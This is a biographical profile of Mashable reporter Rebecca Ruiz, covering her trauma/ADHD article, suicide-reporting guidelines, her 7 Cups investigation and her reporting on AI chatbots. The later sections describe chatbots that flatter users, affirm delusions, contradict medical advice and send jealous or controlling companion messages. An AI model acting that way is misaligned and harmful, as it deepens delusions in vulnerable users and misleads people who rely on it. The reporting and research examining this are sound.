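# Rebecca Ruiz: a Mashable reporter's career in mental health and technology journalism

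## Education, early reporting and the move to Mashable

Rebecca Ruiz is a senior reporter at Mashable, a US news website about technology, entertainment and online culture. She covers mental health, digital culture and technology. According to *Rebecca Ruiz*, her speaker profile for CES, the annual technology show in Las Vegas, she is particularly interested in young people's well-being, AI chatbots and AI's potential role in mental health care. She also investigated 7 Cups, an online platform that connects people seeking emotional support with volunteer listeners. She is not the Rebecca R. Ruiz who reports for The New York Times.

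Ruiz has a B.A. from Sarah Lawrence College and a master's degree from the Graduate School of Journalism at the University of California, Berkeley. Before joining Mashable, she was a staff writer at Forbes, special reports project director at the liberal political magazine The American Prospect, and a staff writer, reporter and editor at NBC News Digital, according to *Rebecca Ruiz*, her profile on the website Mental Health Journalism. The profile gives no dates but apparently lists her jobs from latest to earliest.

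The one firm date from Ruiz's Forbes years is September 2009, when the magazine's website published her story on Smart Choices, a front-of-package label that food companies used to mark healthier products. William Heisel, who wrote *Antidote*, a blog on investigative health reporting, named it one of his ten favorite stories of the year. A few days after it was published, Forbes (2009) reported in an unsigned one-line summary on its health page that large processed-food companies had spent over $1 million on nutritional guidelines for a labeling system that favored their own products. The summary almost certainly referred to Ruiz's story.

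There is much less evidence for the other two jobs. Only the Mental Health Journalism profile documents the Prospect post, and searches turn up no bylined work from the Prospect or NBC. However, Aspen Ideas' *Rebecca Ruiz*, a speaker page from the Aspen Institute's festival, says that she did some of her mental health reporting for NBC News Digital and Forbes. It also lists The Atlantic, Slate, HuffPost and Aeon as outlets for her work.

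### The 2014 article on trauma and ADHD

Ruiz's best-documented early piece appeared in The Atlantic in July 2014. It discusses the possibility that doctors diagnose attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a condition marked by inattention, restlessness and impulsive behavior, in children who are reacting to violence or neglect. Ruiz produced the story for ACEs Too High, a news site about childhood adversity, which republished it as *How childhood trauma could be mistaken for ADHD*. "ACEs" stands for adverse childhood experiences, researchers' term for abuse, neglect and family troubles such as addiction.

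Ruiz builds the article around Nicole Brown, a pediatrician. While training at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, Brown noticed that many of her low-income patients had an ADHD diagnosis, and that many of these children also lived with violence and constant stress. She followed the guidelines, using behavioral therapy and stimulant drugs, but the symptoms often persisted, and she began to suspect trauma. A child who is always watching for danger, or who mentally drifts away from a frightening memory, will look inattentive in a classroom, and a stress response that does not switch off can look like impulsiveness. Heather Forkey, a pediatrician who treats foster children, told Ruiz how she explains this to her patients. She says the body's stress system developed to deal with threats like a tiger, and it shuts down impulse control so that instinct can take over. People who don't know about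 the threat see the child's reaction to it as ADHD.

To test the hunch beyond Baltimore, Brown analyzed a national survey covering more than 65,000 children. Those with an ADHD diagnosis had markedly higher levels of poverty, divorce, violence and family substance abuse. Children with four or more adverse experiences were three times more likely to take ADHD medication, but Ruiz does not name the comparison group, so the figure is hard to interpret. Parents supplied all the answers. HCPLive's *Traumatic Experiences Often Associated with ADHD* lists the nine kinds of adversity covered, including poverty, a parent's death and discrimination. The list does not include direct abuse or neglect of the child, which parents would have had to report against themselves.

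Data from Kate Szymanski, a trauma specialist at Adelphi University, came closer to trauma in the ordinary sense. She examined 63 patients of a children's psychiatric hospital in New York. Most had suffered physical abuse and lived in foster homes, and on average they reported three traumas each. Only 8 percent, about five children, had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), while a third had been diagnosed with ADHD. Szymanski thought this was because anyone can observe hyperactivity, whereas it is much harder to get a history of trauma from a child. The percentages alone do not establish how many of the ADHD diagnoses were wrong, because these children were ill enough to need a psychiatric hospital, not everyone who lives through trauma develops PTSD, and a child can have both disorders.

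Ruiz follows Brown's results with a warning that they are tricky to interpret. Every child in the survey might have been diagnosed correctly, though she thinks that unlikely. The ADHD might also have come before the adversity, since raising a child with behavioral problems might push a family toward money trouble, divorce or even physical abuse, especially if a parent also has ADHD. She adds that there is no convincing evidence that trauma or chronic stress leads to ADHD. Brown drew the modest conclusion that doctors should screen for trauma, because a child who does have ADHD may not improve much until the emotional damage is also treated.

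Ruiz writes in the article that it is unclear how many children are wrongly diagnosed with ADHD each year, then cites a 2010 estimate of nearly 1 million. The research behind that estimate did not examine trauma. It compared the youngest and oldest children in a kindergarten sample of 12,000 and found the youngest 60 percent more likely to have the diagnosis. If that is misdiagnosis, doctors were mistaking immaturity for a disorder, and the figure is not a count of traumatized children.

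The article also explains why clinicians miss trauma. Brown's appointments lasted 15 minutes, perhaps 30. Children hide abuse to protect their families, or have come to see it as normal. No brain scan or genetic test can confirm ADHD, and the latest edition of American psychiatry's diagnostic manual had dropped a caution about distinguishing ADHD from the effects of a chaotic home. A mistake matters because the treatments differ. Some clinicians worried about giving stimulants to a child who already feels agitated and on guard, and behavioral therapy for ADHD teaches organization and time management, which does little for fear. The alternatives Ruiz describes also involve parents, and insurers did not always pay for the parents' group training sessions.

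The article found readers quickly. On July 9, *Is It ADHD Or Trauma?* (2014), a post on Andrew Sullivan's blog The Dish, quoted it and credited Ruiz. Caroline Miller of the Child Mind Institute, a children's mental health charity, called it excellent in *How Trauma Can Be Misdiagnosed as ADHD*, but her summary left out the possibility that ADHD contributes to a family's troubles. Others were even less precise about the same research. LAist's *Could childhood trauma lead to a misdiagnosis of ADHD?* (2014) introduced a radio interview with Caelan Kuban, a psychologist who also appears in Ruiz's article, by claiming that a child with an ADHD diagnosis has most likely also been through prolonged stress or trauma. Ruiz had claimed only that such children report more adversity than others. HCPLive reported that 42.6 percent of the diagnosed children in the survey had two or more of the nine adverse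 experiences, which included divorce.

Later research has strengthened the evidence for a link between childhood adversity and ADHD but has not established what causes what. *Associations Between Adverse Childhood Experiences and ADHD Diagnosis and Severity* (2017), a fuller analysis by Brown's team, covered 76,227 children. After adjustment for social background, children with mental illness in the family had 55 percent higher odds of ADHD, and those exposed to neighborhood violence had 47 percent higher odds. Children who had experienced more kinds of adversity were more likely to be diagnosed. *Understanding the association between adverse childhood experiences*, a 2022 meta-analysis of 70 studies, found that exposure to any adverse experience was associated with 1.68 times the odds of ADHD, though results varied widely between studies.

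*Is there evidence of a causal link* (Bali, Sonuga-Barke and colleagues, 2023), the most useful work on cause, reviewed 11 studies that had followed people over years. All 11 found an association between maltreatment and ADHD. Five offered evidence that maltreatment came first, and two that ADHD did. Even in the five, some children may have had symptoms before anyone first measured them. One of the 11 studies followed children whom British families had adopted from Romanian institutions. Those who had spent more than six months in severe deprivation showed more inattention and overactivity than those who had spent less, and their ADHD was more likely to persist into adulthood. Ruiz's remark that no convincing evidence connects trauma to the development of ADHD now looks too strong, at least for extreme neglect. Her larger caution about which causes which still holds, since Bali and colleagues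 call the evidence on it conflicting. None of these studies measured how many children have the wrong diagnosis, which was the article's question.

Medical advice has moved in the direction her sources wanted. Forkey later co-wrote a clinical report on maltreated children, *Children Exposed to Maltreatment* (Keeshin, Forkey and colleagues, 2020). In its summary of the report, the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP, 2020) urged doctors to consider psychotherapy and other help, and not to rely too heavily on drugs they probably prescribe too often to abused children.

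### Titles and roles at Mashable

Her profiles at CES, Aspen Ideas and Mental Health Journalism do not include the year she joined Mashable or mention any work on its social good coverage. The photograph on the Mental Health Journalism profile is in a folder from July 2019, which suggests that she was at Mashable by then, although the text could be newer than the photograph. Both that profile and the Aspen Ideas one give her title as senior features writer. The Aspen Ideas profile has a photograph whose label includes the year 2021, and it gives her subject as the intersection of mental health and digital culture.

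The Association of Health Care Journalists later called Ruiz a senior reporter in the headline of its interview about the 7 Cups series, *How a Mashable senior reporter exposed hidden dangers*. CES used the same job title for a session on youth mental health and technology in January 2026. In the association's interview, Ruiz said she had reported on mental health for more than a decade and named suicide prevention as one of her areas of expertise.

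Much of her work outside reporting draws on that expertise. She mentors other journalists on pitching mental health stories to editors, science writing, and covering suicide and trauma. She also sits on the Ethical Reporting Advisory Committee of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention (AFSP), a US charity that funds research and runs education programs. According to AFSP's *Journalists Leading on Ethical Reporting on Suicide*, the committee's seven members are all journalists, including a classical radio host and a USA Today columnist. They help the foundation revise its reporting guidelines to address the problems reporters encounter, and they promote the guidelines among colleagues. They also gave feedback on the foundation's training course for newsrooms.

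At the 2024 South by Southwest conference in Austin, Ruiz moderated a panel on the same subject with the actress Ashley Judd, the foundation's chief medical officer Christine Yu Moutier, and a radio executive. AFSP's *Promoting Safe Reporting on Suicide at the SXSW Conference* (2024) calls her a "Senior Journalist", a title that doesn't appear in any of her profiles.

### What the suicide reporting guidelines ask

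The guidelines exist because news of one suicide can influence other people who are already at risk, an effect known as contagion. AFSP's *Ethical Reporting Guidelines for Media* links that risk to particular habits of coverage, so most of its eleven points concern things a reporter or editor can change.

Under the guidelines, journalists should write that a person "died by suicide" and avoid "committed", which AFSP traces to the time when suicide was a crime. Moutier told the panel that people don't use the word for other health outcomes, such as cancer. Journalists should also not call an attempt successful or failed, describe suicide as an "epidemic", or say that rates are "skyrocketing". AFSP asks newsrooms to leave out the method, the location and any note, to publish no pictures of the scene, to keep the story off the front page, and to keep the word "suicide" out of the headline and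 opening paragraph. Repeated coverage adds to the risk, most of all when the person was famous. Reporters should also wait before interviewing bereaved relatives or people who have survived an attempt.

AFSP's advice on causes is probably the hardest to apply. It asks journalists not to attribute a death to a single event, such as a divorce or a lost job, because suicide has several causes and naming only one makes it look inevitable. Stories should tell readers that treatment exists and that people recover, and should always give a crisis line (in the United States, call or text 988).

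Much of this advice differs from normal newsroom practice. Reporters learn to put who, what, when and where at the top of a story, and AFSP acknowledged after the panel that its advice can seem to conflict with that. The advice is harder to follow when a story is about responsibility, because a reporter examining whether a school or a company failed someone who died has to describe the failure without presenting it as the whole explanation for the death.

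Ruiz argues that reporters need the guidelines because too few know them. "Journalists frequently don't learn these guidelines in their newsrooms", she said in AFSP's *Digital Studio Helps Journalism, Entertainment and Social Media Sectors Drive Safe Storytelling* (2026), a press release for the Safe Storytelling Studio, the foundation's new online library of advice. She added that every journalist needs them, including those who never expect to cover a suicide. She was speaking as a member of the committee, in a release promoting the Studio. The Studio's advice has since extended to her own beat, with four tips for reporting on AI in the context of suicide on its home page, AFSP's *Suicide and Safe Storytelling*.

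## The investigation of the emotional support platform 7 Cups

Ruiz's knowledge of suicide prevention shaped the best-documented project of her Mashable years, a five-story series on 7 Cups. Glen Moriarty, a psychologist, launched the platform in 2013 after noticing how much better he felt when his wife, a therapist, listened to him talk through a problem. Most people don't live with a therapist, so he wanted to offer them something between a friend, who may be busy or hard to confide in, and therapy, which costs money, requires an appointment and still carries a stigma. This account of the founding comes from the company's own material in *The Technology Suite* (2018), a status report to a state commission by the California Mental Health Services Authority (CalMHSA), an agency through which counties run joint projects.

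A person looking for help, whom 7 Cups calls a member, asks for a chat. The site alerts available listeners, and the first to respond gets the conversation. Members can also choose a listener by profile. The two exchange typed messages, and the listener knows only what the member discloses. Members cannot chat privately with each other, but they meet in group chatrooms and forums, which some members and listeners moderate.

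Anyone can volunteer as a listener on 7 Cups. In 2018 the company said that volunteers had to take an online course in active listening, which means concentrating on what the speaker is saying and reflecting it back. They also had to get a perfect score on a quiz and complete a practice chat. 7 Cups said it reviewed every listener and might run a background check. Listeners were not supposed to give medical or psychological advice, and the course covered when to refer someone to a professional. They did not need to have been through anything similar to the people they listened to, so they do not always offer peer support in the strict sense.

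Much of the appeal of 7 Cups is its price. According to an alert from the Clinical Social Work Association, the volunteers, chatrooms and forums are free, while text therapy costs $159 a month and a plan with a weekly video call costs $299. Anonymity probably matters too, especially to teenagers who do not want their parents to know. Ruiz accepts the case for such services. She told the Association of Health Care Journalists in June 2024 that not everybody needs or wants therapy, and that she thought it important to connect people with someone who cares.

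### From a planned explainer to five stories

The series began in October 2022, when several companies pitched Ruiz essentially the same service, talking to somebody to feel less lonely. She already knew of 7 Cups and of peer support specialists, who combine their own experience with specific training. She thought it could be empowering if a number of platforms now offered something similar. She planned what Mashable calls a "utility", an article explaining what the platforms are and how they work.

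Then Ruiz started talking to users, and found people describing bad experiences with 7 Cups on Reddit and the blogging site Medium. She searched further and found a report by the University of California, Irvine, on a state mental health project. It mentioned that 7 Cups had held a multimillion-dollar California contract, which had ended without explanation, and Ruiz wanted to know what had happened.

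Ruiz looked for sources on social media, where some people had already discussed the problems publicly. She also approached people involved with the platform who believed in its mission and were sad or frustrated about what they had seen. Some of them introduced her to others. She tested the sign-up process by opening fake accounts on 7 Cups, some for adults and some for minors, and lost count of how many she had opened.

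Ruiz first expected to write one story, then at least two, with the California contract as a separate piece. Her editor later suggested splitting the material on the platform itself into two stories, one about teenagers and one about trolling and abuse. Another piece explained why online child exploitation is so hard to fight. The series also covered competitors, including Wisdo Health, Circles and HearMe. Ruiz left out a good deal, such as reporting on the platforms' business models, because it did not suit Mashable's audience.

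### Teen safety, abuse and the difficulty of fighting exploitation

In the most serious case, a 42-year-old man pretending to be 15 received explicit photos from a 14-year-old girl and urged her to leave her family and join him in another state. C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that represents victims of online abuse, described the case in a summary of the series on its website. The firm has an interest in the subject because its founder, Carrie Goldberg, was one of Ruiz's sources, and the page ends by inviting victims to get in touch. But the case fits what Ruiz found when she tested the site and was able to open accounts as a minor, though she is an adult.

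Adult users also encountered abuse, including talk of sexual acts and fetishes, and some who had come for help were told to kill themselves. Ruiz concluded that bad actors could misuse such platforms and "probably cause more damage than benefit".

Others have reported similar problems. Common Sense Media's *Parents' Guide to 7 Cups* says the tone is generally supportive and positive, but warns that troubling posts and a lack of oversight could make the app harmful to some teenagers. Lauren Krouse, another journalist, signed up as someone seeking help. She said that listeners asked for private information, tried to move the conversation off the platform and tried to make it sexual.

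This evidence shows that serious harm happened but not how often, and Ruiz's remark about damage and benefit depends on having some idea of the frequency. In the company's own figures, which CalMHSA reproduced in 2018, 75.8 percent of participants said they felt much better after talking to a listener, and 70 percent of research participants rated the volunteers as at least as effective as traditional psychotherapy. But these are satisfaction ratings, which are a poor way to detect grooming because a lonely teenager may think very highly of the person manipulating her.

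Carrie Goldberg attributes the difficulty of fighting exploitation mainly to the law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects US platforms from liability for what their users post. Goldberg told Mashable that founders and investors therefore expect to be immune and do not necessarily consider how people might abuse a product. Her firm tries to get around Section 230 with product liability claims, which target a platform's design. It used this approach against Omegle, a site that paired strangers for chats and has since closed.

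Privacy is a further obstacle. In a policy quoted by the Mozilla Foundation, 7 Cups says it generally does not monitor chat transcripts, though it may occasionally review them for quality or safety, or when it detects suspicious activity. People are more likely to confide in a listener if nobody else is reading, but this also means staff may not notice an abusive conversation until somebody reports it.

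In material it gave California in 2018, 7 Cups said a "robust system of quality control and moderation" kept the space safe. Neither Ruiz's interview nor the law firm's summary includes the company's response to the series, although the company may well have given one to Mashable.

### The California contract

Ruiz described the contract as one with the state of California, though the buyer was technically CalMHSA, acting for a group of counties. The project, first called the Technology Suite and later Help@Hand, was funded under the state's Mental Health Services Act and had a total budget of about $101 million. A state commission approved the first two counties, Los Angeles and Kern, in October 2017.

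Before the counties chose 7 Cups, CalMHSA asked companies to submit their qualifications, and a panel reviewed them. The approved vendors then demonstrated their products in person, and county staff and people with experience of mental illness tried the apps. In spring 2018 the project picked 7 Cups and Mindstrong. 7 Cups was to provide the chats with listeners and a chatbot that could guide users through exercises. Mindstrong would look for early signs of illness in the way people used their phones. In a later presentation, CalMHSA recorded a small deployment of 7 Cups in Modoc, Kern and Orange counties in the summer of 2018.

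The project ran into trouble within a year. According to the timeline in *Mental Health Services Act (MHSA) Innovation Technology Suite Evaluation* (Sorkin, Mukamel and colleagues, 2020), compiled for UC Irvine, project leaders approved a plan for developing 7 Cups in early 2019, and the counties tested whether it met the minimum standard for a usable product. That spring they paused development of both apps. By September, 7 Cups had received 30 days' notice that its contract would end "for convenience", a standard legal term that normally lets a customer leave without accusing the supplier of breaking the contract. This probably accounts for the missing explanation that caught Ruiz's attention.

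The fullest criticism came from Cal Voices, a mental health advocacy group, whose paper appears among the handouts for MHSOAC's *Commission Teleconference Meeting* (2020). MHSOAC is the state commission that had approved the project. Cal Voices calculated that 7 Cups had received at least $6.7 million, much of it for developing a product that never met the minimum standard. It called the reasons for the removal unknown, but listed several problems:

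- One listener used a Confederate flag as a symbol.
- Evaluators found the interface confusing and overloaded.
- The app could detect a user's location, which raised privacy concerns.
- An unspecified serious issue involving a user led the project to put 7 Cups on hold.

Cal Voices had opposed the project from the start, and some details in its account are doubtful. It wrote that the project dropped 7 Cups before launch, which overlooks the small deployment in 2018. It also claimed that nobody began work on safety and privacy guidelines until February 2019, but CalMHSA had reported in July 2018 that a consultant had already drafted an initial set. However, Cal Voices had obtained internal documents through public records requests, and it cited UC Irvine's quarterly reports and project meeting minutes for many of its claims.

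Safety may have been one reason 7 Cups' involvement in the project ended, but there is also a more ordinary explanation. Sorkin and colleagues wrote that the project had learned, as more counties joined, that two apps could not meet everyone's needs, and it invited new vendors to apply in September 2019. Cal Voices also reported that CalMHSA and the counties had decided it was not feasible to build the apps into county health systems. But Mindstrong faced the same difficulties and stayed in the project, though in only one county. Something specific to 7 Cups therefore seems likely to have contributed, and the unexplained incident is the obvious candidate. Neither the UC Irvine timeline nor the Cal Voices paper includes a statement from CalMHSA or 7 Cups that would settle whether safety was the reason.

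### Ruiz's argument about growth and verification

Ruiz gives a commercial explanation for weak identity checks. Emotional support platforms want to sell to employers, insurers and employee assistance programs, which provide counseling to companies' staff. To attract these customers, a platform needs a very large number of users. Every check at sign-up puts some people off, so a platform trying to grow quickly has an incentive to check less.

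7 Cups used its size as a selling point. The material it gave California advertised more than 260,000 listeners in 189 countries and 413,555 people helped in Los Angeles County alone. The company also said it reached 1 to 3 percent of the population in any given region. Sorkin and colleagues, who were not studying verification, found that few users of 20 mental health apps with similar features came back after the day they downloaded the app. This strengthens Ruiz's case, because a company that loses users this quickly has to keep recruiting and has more reason not to turn anyone away at sign-up.

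Ruiz said she could not have opened fake accounts on other platforms as she did on 7 Cups, because most of them are not free. "If you're free, anybody can walk in the door", she told the Association of Health Care Journalists. But by her own account, these companies are competing for the same employers and insurers. If pressure to grow were enough to produce weak checks, the competitors should have been easy to enter too. Her test is therefore better evidence about free access than about the pursuit of corporate customers. The two may still be connected, since offering a free service is a quick way to increase the numbers that those customers want to see.

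Charging users is also a crude safety measure. It should discourage trolls, because each new account costs money and a payment can often be traced, but it does not prove that a user is 15 or that an adult means well. It would also shut out people who came to 7 Cups because they could not afford anything else.

A platform could instead check its listeners carefully and let the people seeking help stay anonymous. This would slow the recruitment of volunteers and do nothing about abusive members in the chatrooms, but it would cover the people who hold private conversations with strangers in distress. The training, quiz and reviews that 7 Cups described in 2018 were a version of this, but Krouse's experience suggests that they did not work. In *Are You Being Scammed by Your "Online Therapist"?*, psychologist Lisa Marie Bobby recounts that Krouse applied to be a listener and typed gibberish when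 the form asked about her experience of helping people. The site approved her anyway. Bobby, who interviewed Krouse and Ruiz for her podcast, owns a counseling business that competes with online therapy, but Krouse's test is simple enough for anyone to repeat.

Ruiz concludes more broadly that good intentions in mental health technology do not guarantee good results for everybody. "No matter how noble the intentions are, it's still the internet", she said. She objects that vulnerable young people have to look for help in places not built with their safety in mind, but she does not argue that such platforms should close.

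### Reception and later events

The response that meant most to Ruiz was a note from a source who had never thought their voice would matter. Some of the people she interviewed had tried to make 7 Cups safer and failed. Many people working in digital mental health also thanked her for drawing attention to a largely unregulated field. She thought the Food and Drug Administration might eventually regulate such platforms more closely, but that until then journalism was one of the few ways to hold them accountable.

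Ruiz kept reporting on 7 Cups, and on April 17, 2025, Mashable published her article on fake profiles in the company's therapist directory, according to the references in PrivacyTools' copy of the Wikipedia entry on 7 Cups. The Clinical Social Work Association warned its members that 7 Cups was apparently copying therapists' details from Psychology Today and other sites and presenting them as its own providers. Therapists who wanted referrals had to pay $39.99 a month. The review site Choosing Therapy, a competitor with its own therapist directory, estimated that fewer than 70 therapists might actually be working on 7 Cups, although the 7 Cups directory listed more than 100,000. *The Ghost Network Behind 7 Cups*, by Choosing Therapy's editor Abigail Rueger, appeared a week after Ruiz's article and examined the listings and the company's defense.

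Bobby reports that therapists have since brought a class action against 7 Cups over the profiles. The suit is the most concrete consequence so far, and it concerns the directory more than the dangers to teenagers that Ruiz described in 2024. California had dropped the company years before her series. Signing up as a listener has apparently become even easier. When Krouse applied again, she found that 7 Cups no longer required the test chat and that the whole application could take three minutes.

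## Reporting on AI chatbots and companion apps

In 2025 Ruiz's beat expanded from platforms that connect people with human listeners to include software that people confide in. An AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is a program that answers in conversational text. An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant. "AI psychosis" is an informal label for delusions or paranoia that appear alongside intense chatbot use, including existing delusions that get worse. The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* notes that it is not a clinical diagnosis. An AI scribe is software that records a clinical or therapy session and writes the notes.

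The main source on this work is Karen Blum's *AI psychosis*, an interview with Ruiz for the Association of Health Care Journalists (AHCJ). The interview is undated but took place after August 11, 2025, when the social media post behind one of the stories appeared. It was probably close to September 16, the date of a panel with both women, according to AHCJ's *AI chatbots and mental health* (2025).

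Ruiz's story on AI scribes came first, earlier in 2025. She looked at the ethics, privacy and security of using them in therapy, where a recording may contain things the patient has told no one else. She thinks the subject gets little attention compared with AI that reads mammograms, although it matters a lot to patients and professionals. By the time she spoke to Blum, she had also published stories on AI psychosis and AI boyfriends, both probably that summer. A fourth, on why people should not use ChatGPT as a therapist, was apparently still under way, and she had interviewed a source for it the day before.

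### The AI psychosis story

The idea came from a New York Times report, apparently from early August 2025, on how ChatGPT could plant delusions and then reinforce them in very long conversations. As Ruiz described the report to Blum, a chatbot that makes a factual mistake early on keeps building on it. If the user asks whether any of this is real, the chatbot may reply that it is, and that they have found a new scientific concept or a hugely valuable business idea.

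The following week Ruiz saw a post on X by Keith Sakata, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). She told Blum that Sakata had already admitted 12 people to the hospital that year for AI-related psychosis. In the post, which Dazed reproduced, Sakata wrote that he had "seen 12 people hospitalized after losing touch with reality because of AI", so he may not have admitted all of them himself. "Because of AI" is also a stronger claim than the one he later made to Ruiz.

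Ruiz added two sources to complement him. She already knew Darlene King, the American Psychiatric Association's expert on mental health IT, from the AI scribes story, and wanted her professional opinion of the phenomenon. Etienne Brisson had appeared in the Times report. He founded The Human Line Project after a relative drew him into a conversation about the relative's delusions, and he had spoken to a number of people who said they had experienced AI psychosis. His project connects such people for peer support.

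The Wall Street Journal had profiled a man with such delusions in July, before Ruiz's article, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*. Ruiz chose to explain the term "AI psychosis", much as she had first planned to explain emotional support platforms before the 7 Cups series grew. AHCJ's glossary entry *AI Psychosis*, which draws on her article, lists warning signs such as not eating, not sleeping, missing work and withdrawing from other people. Sakata's patients were isolated young and middle-aged adults. Such cases tend to involve a romance with the chatbot, religion or spirituality, or a grand discovery. Treatment can include cognitive behavioral therapy, antipsychotics and mood stabilizers.

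Ruiz most wanted readers to understand that experts do not believe AI causes psychosis by itself. Sakata told her that AI could "supercharge" a person's existing vulnerability. Ruiz also wanted readers to know that very long, intense conversations about big ideas might bring on symptoms of psychosis, but that nobody would suddenly develop schizophrenia.

The best later evidence mostly supports Ruiz's reporting on vulnerability. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026. They found 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. In 18 cases the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms, and in three it seemed to have triggered symptoms in someone previously healthy. In most of the others,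 AI had become the subject of the delusion. Twenty-five of the 28 had a history of psychiatric medication.

However, 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, a much larger share than among patients who had used chatbots harmlessly, so the distinction offers little reassurance to people who have never been psychotic. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), also at UCSF, reported a case of new-onset psychosis associated with a chatbot. The distinction also has a logical problem, because anyone who becomes psychotic can be said afterwards to have been vulnerable. An expert in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* gave a more careful version of it, saying that AI can start the spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions.

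The evidence on schizophrenia is less clear. Hamilton Morrin of King's College London told Scientific American that the cases his team analyzed showed delusions but none of the hallucinations or disordered thinking typical of a chronic psychotic disorder. Seven of the Vanderbilt patients had a schizophrenia diagnosis, but that does not mean a chatbot caused the disorder.

### Seven boyfriends on Character.AI

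Ruiz spent months "dating" seven chatbot boyfriends on Character.AI, where users build characters for other people to talk to. Some were "bad boys", a genre that draws in younger users. She wanted to understand why millions of people, especially teenage girls and young women, form attachments to AI companions, including toxic ones. This account comes from the description of *She dated 7 Character AI boyfriends... Here's what she learned*, an episode of the podcast Making Sense of AI 2gether that was online by mid-December 2025. She discussed the project in the episode, which also covered validation, jealousy and control. The project may be the AI boyfriend story she had mentioned to Blum, or a later one.

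One saved conversation is enough to prove that a chatbot can produce jealous or controlling messages, just as Ruiz's fake accounts proved that an adult could register on 7 Cups as a minor. But a test like this cannot show how often chatbots produce such messages or how the messages affect a 15-year-old, because Ruiz is an adult who knew she was on assignment, seven characters are a tiny sample, and a chatbot's replies depend heavily on what the user types. She can describe how months of validation feel better than a survey can, but hers is one person's reaction and probably a more guarded one than most.

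Lee and Joseph, in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, put Character.AI's audience at over 20 million monthly active users, a figure that is not limited to people in romantic relationships with chatbots. Bhat, in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, surveyed 344 users and identified patterns of addictive use and a sense of a growing relationship, but also described the platform as a new way to explore one's identity. The survey gives a closer view of ordinary users' experience than Ruiz's reporting could, but it cannot establish what share of the 20 million are in trouble.

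The company has since filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection, on October 12, 2026, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*. Its platform was still running when it announced the filing. Earlier in the year, it had settled several lawsuits over teenagers' self-harm and suicide, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the platform, with an offer worth over $32 million. The sale still needs a judge's approval at a hearing on December 7 and 8.

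The Character.AI sale includes users' conversations. In the Fortune article *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, Hong (2026) reported that the company had more than 21 million US accounts and that 42 attorneys general opposed the terms. The company has since said that the buyer will not receive any accounts of under-18s. That probably does not protect people who have turned 18 since they wrote the messages, or children who gave a false age.

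### The feedback loop

Ruiz told Blum that users and chatbots form a feedback loop. Users treat the chatbot as human and look for confirmation of what they already believe, and the chatbot affirms what they tell it and sounds authoritative. Agreement that seems to come from an expert is more convincing than ordinary flattery, so the user grows more certain, writes with more certainty, and gets more agreement. Ruiz thinks this draws people in whether they want a boyfriend or an opinion on a business idea. Her explanation came partly from a conversation with a source for the ChatGPT therapy story.

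Researchers have since proposed much the same thing. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest that a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with a chatbot's sycophancy (its tendency to agree) and its false statements. They call this mechanism provisional. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s, using excerpts from his chatbot conversations. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice, although drugs had triggered the episode.

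The Vanderbilt study only partly supports the theory. Its largest category, amplification, covers cases in which a chatbot validated distorted ideas, which fits the theory. Bergson and colleagues also had a category for harmful stories that the user and chatbot develop together over many exchanges, which is closer to a full loop, but they put nobody in it. This may be because they read clinicians' notes and had no chat logs. A psychiatrist may well note that ChatGPT agreed with a patient without recording how the idea developed over 300 messages.

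The loop also depends on the model. Twenty-four of the 28 Vanderbilt cases appeared in the records after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy. But more people were probably using chatbots by then too, and Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation. They also cite simulations in which a later model, GPT-5.2 Instant, was more likely to challenge delusional premises. In October 2025, OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it had trained ChatGPT to recognize distress better and had added reminders to take breaks. It estimated that the update cut undesired replies by 65 percent, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The experts it consulted found a 39 percent improvement in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.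 So a company can weaken the loop by changing the product, as the professionals who responded to Ruiz's story were asking companies to do.

### Secrecy and intensity as warning signs

Ruiz thinks the quality and intensity of a relationship with a chatbot matter more than whether the user calls it a friend, a partner or a coach. She would ask how many hours a day someone spends on the chatbot. She would also ask whether they tell it things they won't tell anybody else, which she called "a red flag".

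*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a case that fits this closely. A 19-year-old man's psychosis barely improved after six weeks of medication, and his parents noticed that he had become more secretive and spent most evenings alone with a chatbot. He had already been withdrawn and delusional before treatment began, so the secrecy and long hours may have been a result of his illness as much as a cause. They are still useful warning signs for a worried parent.

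Secrecy is too common to be a good warning sign. Awesome Capital's *More Youths Report Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026), a blog post about a nationally representative US survey, says that 19.2 percent of people aged 12 to 21 used chatbots for mental health advice in 2025, and that 63.3 percent of respondents had not discussed this use with anyone. Hiding the habit differs somewhat from telling a chatbot one's secrets, but if most young users keep quiet, silence alone cannot identify the few in danger. Many are probably embarrassed, or want the privacy that also attracted people to 7 Cups. Hours of use combined with lost sleep or missed work would be a better signal. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records to look for markers of a crisis, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI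 psychosis*.

### Chatbots as a public health story

Ruiz considers chatbots "a public health story", though she said health reporters may see them as a technology story. She wants more health reporters to cover uses of AI outside conventional medicine, including friendship, romance and coaching. Her argument depends on how many people use chatbots this way, but she told Blum that the data were not good enough to say how many rely on them as they would on a therapist.

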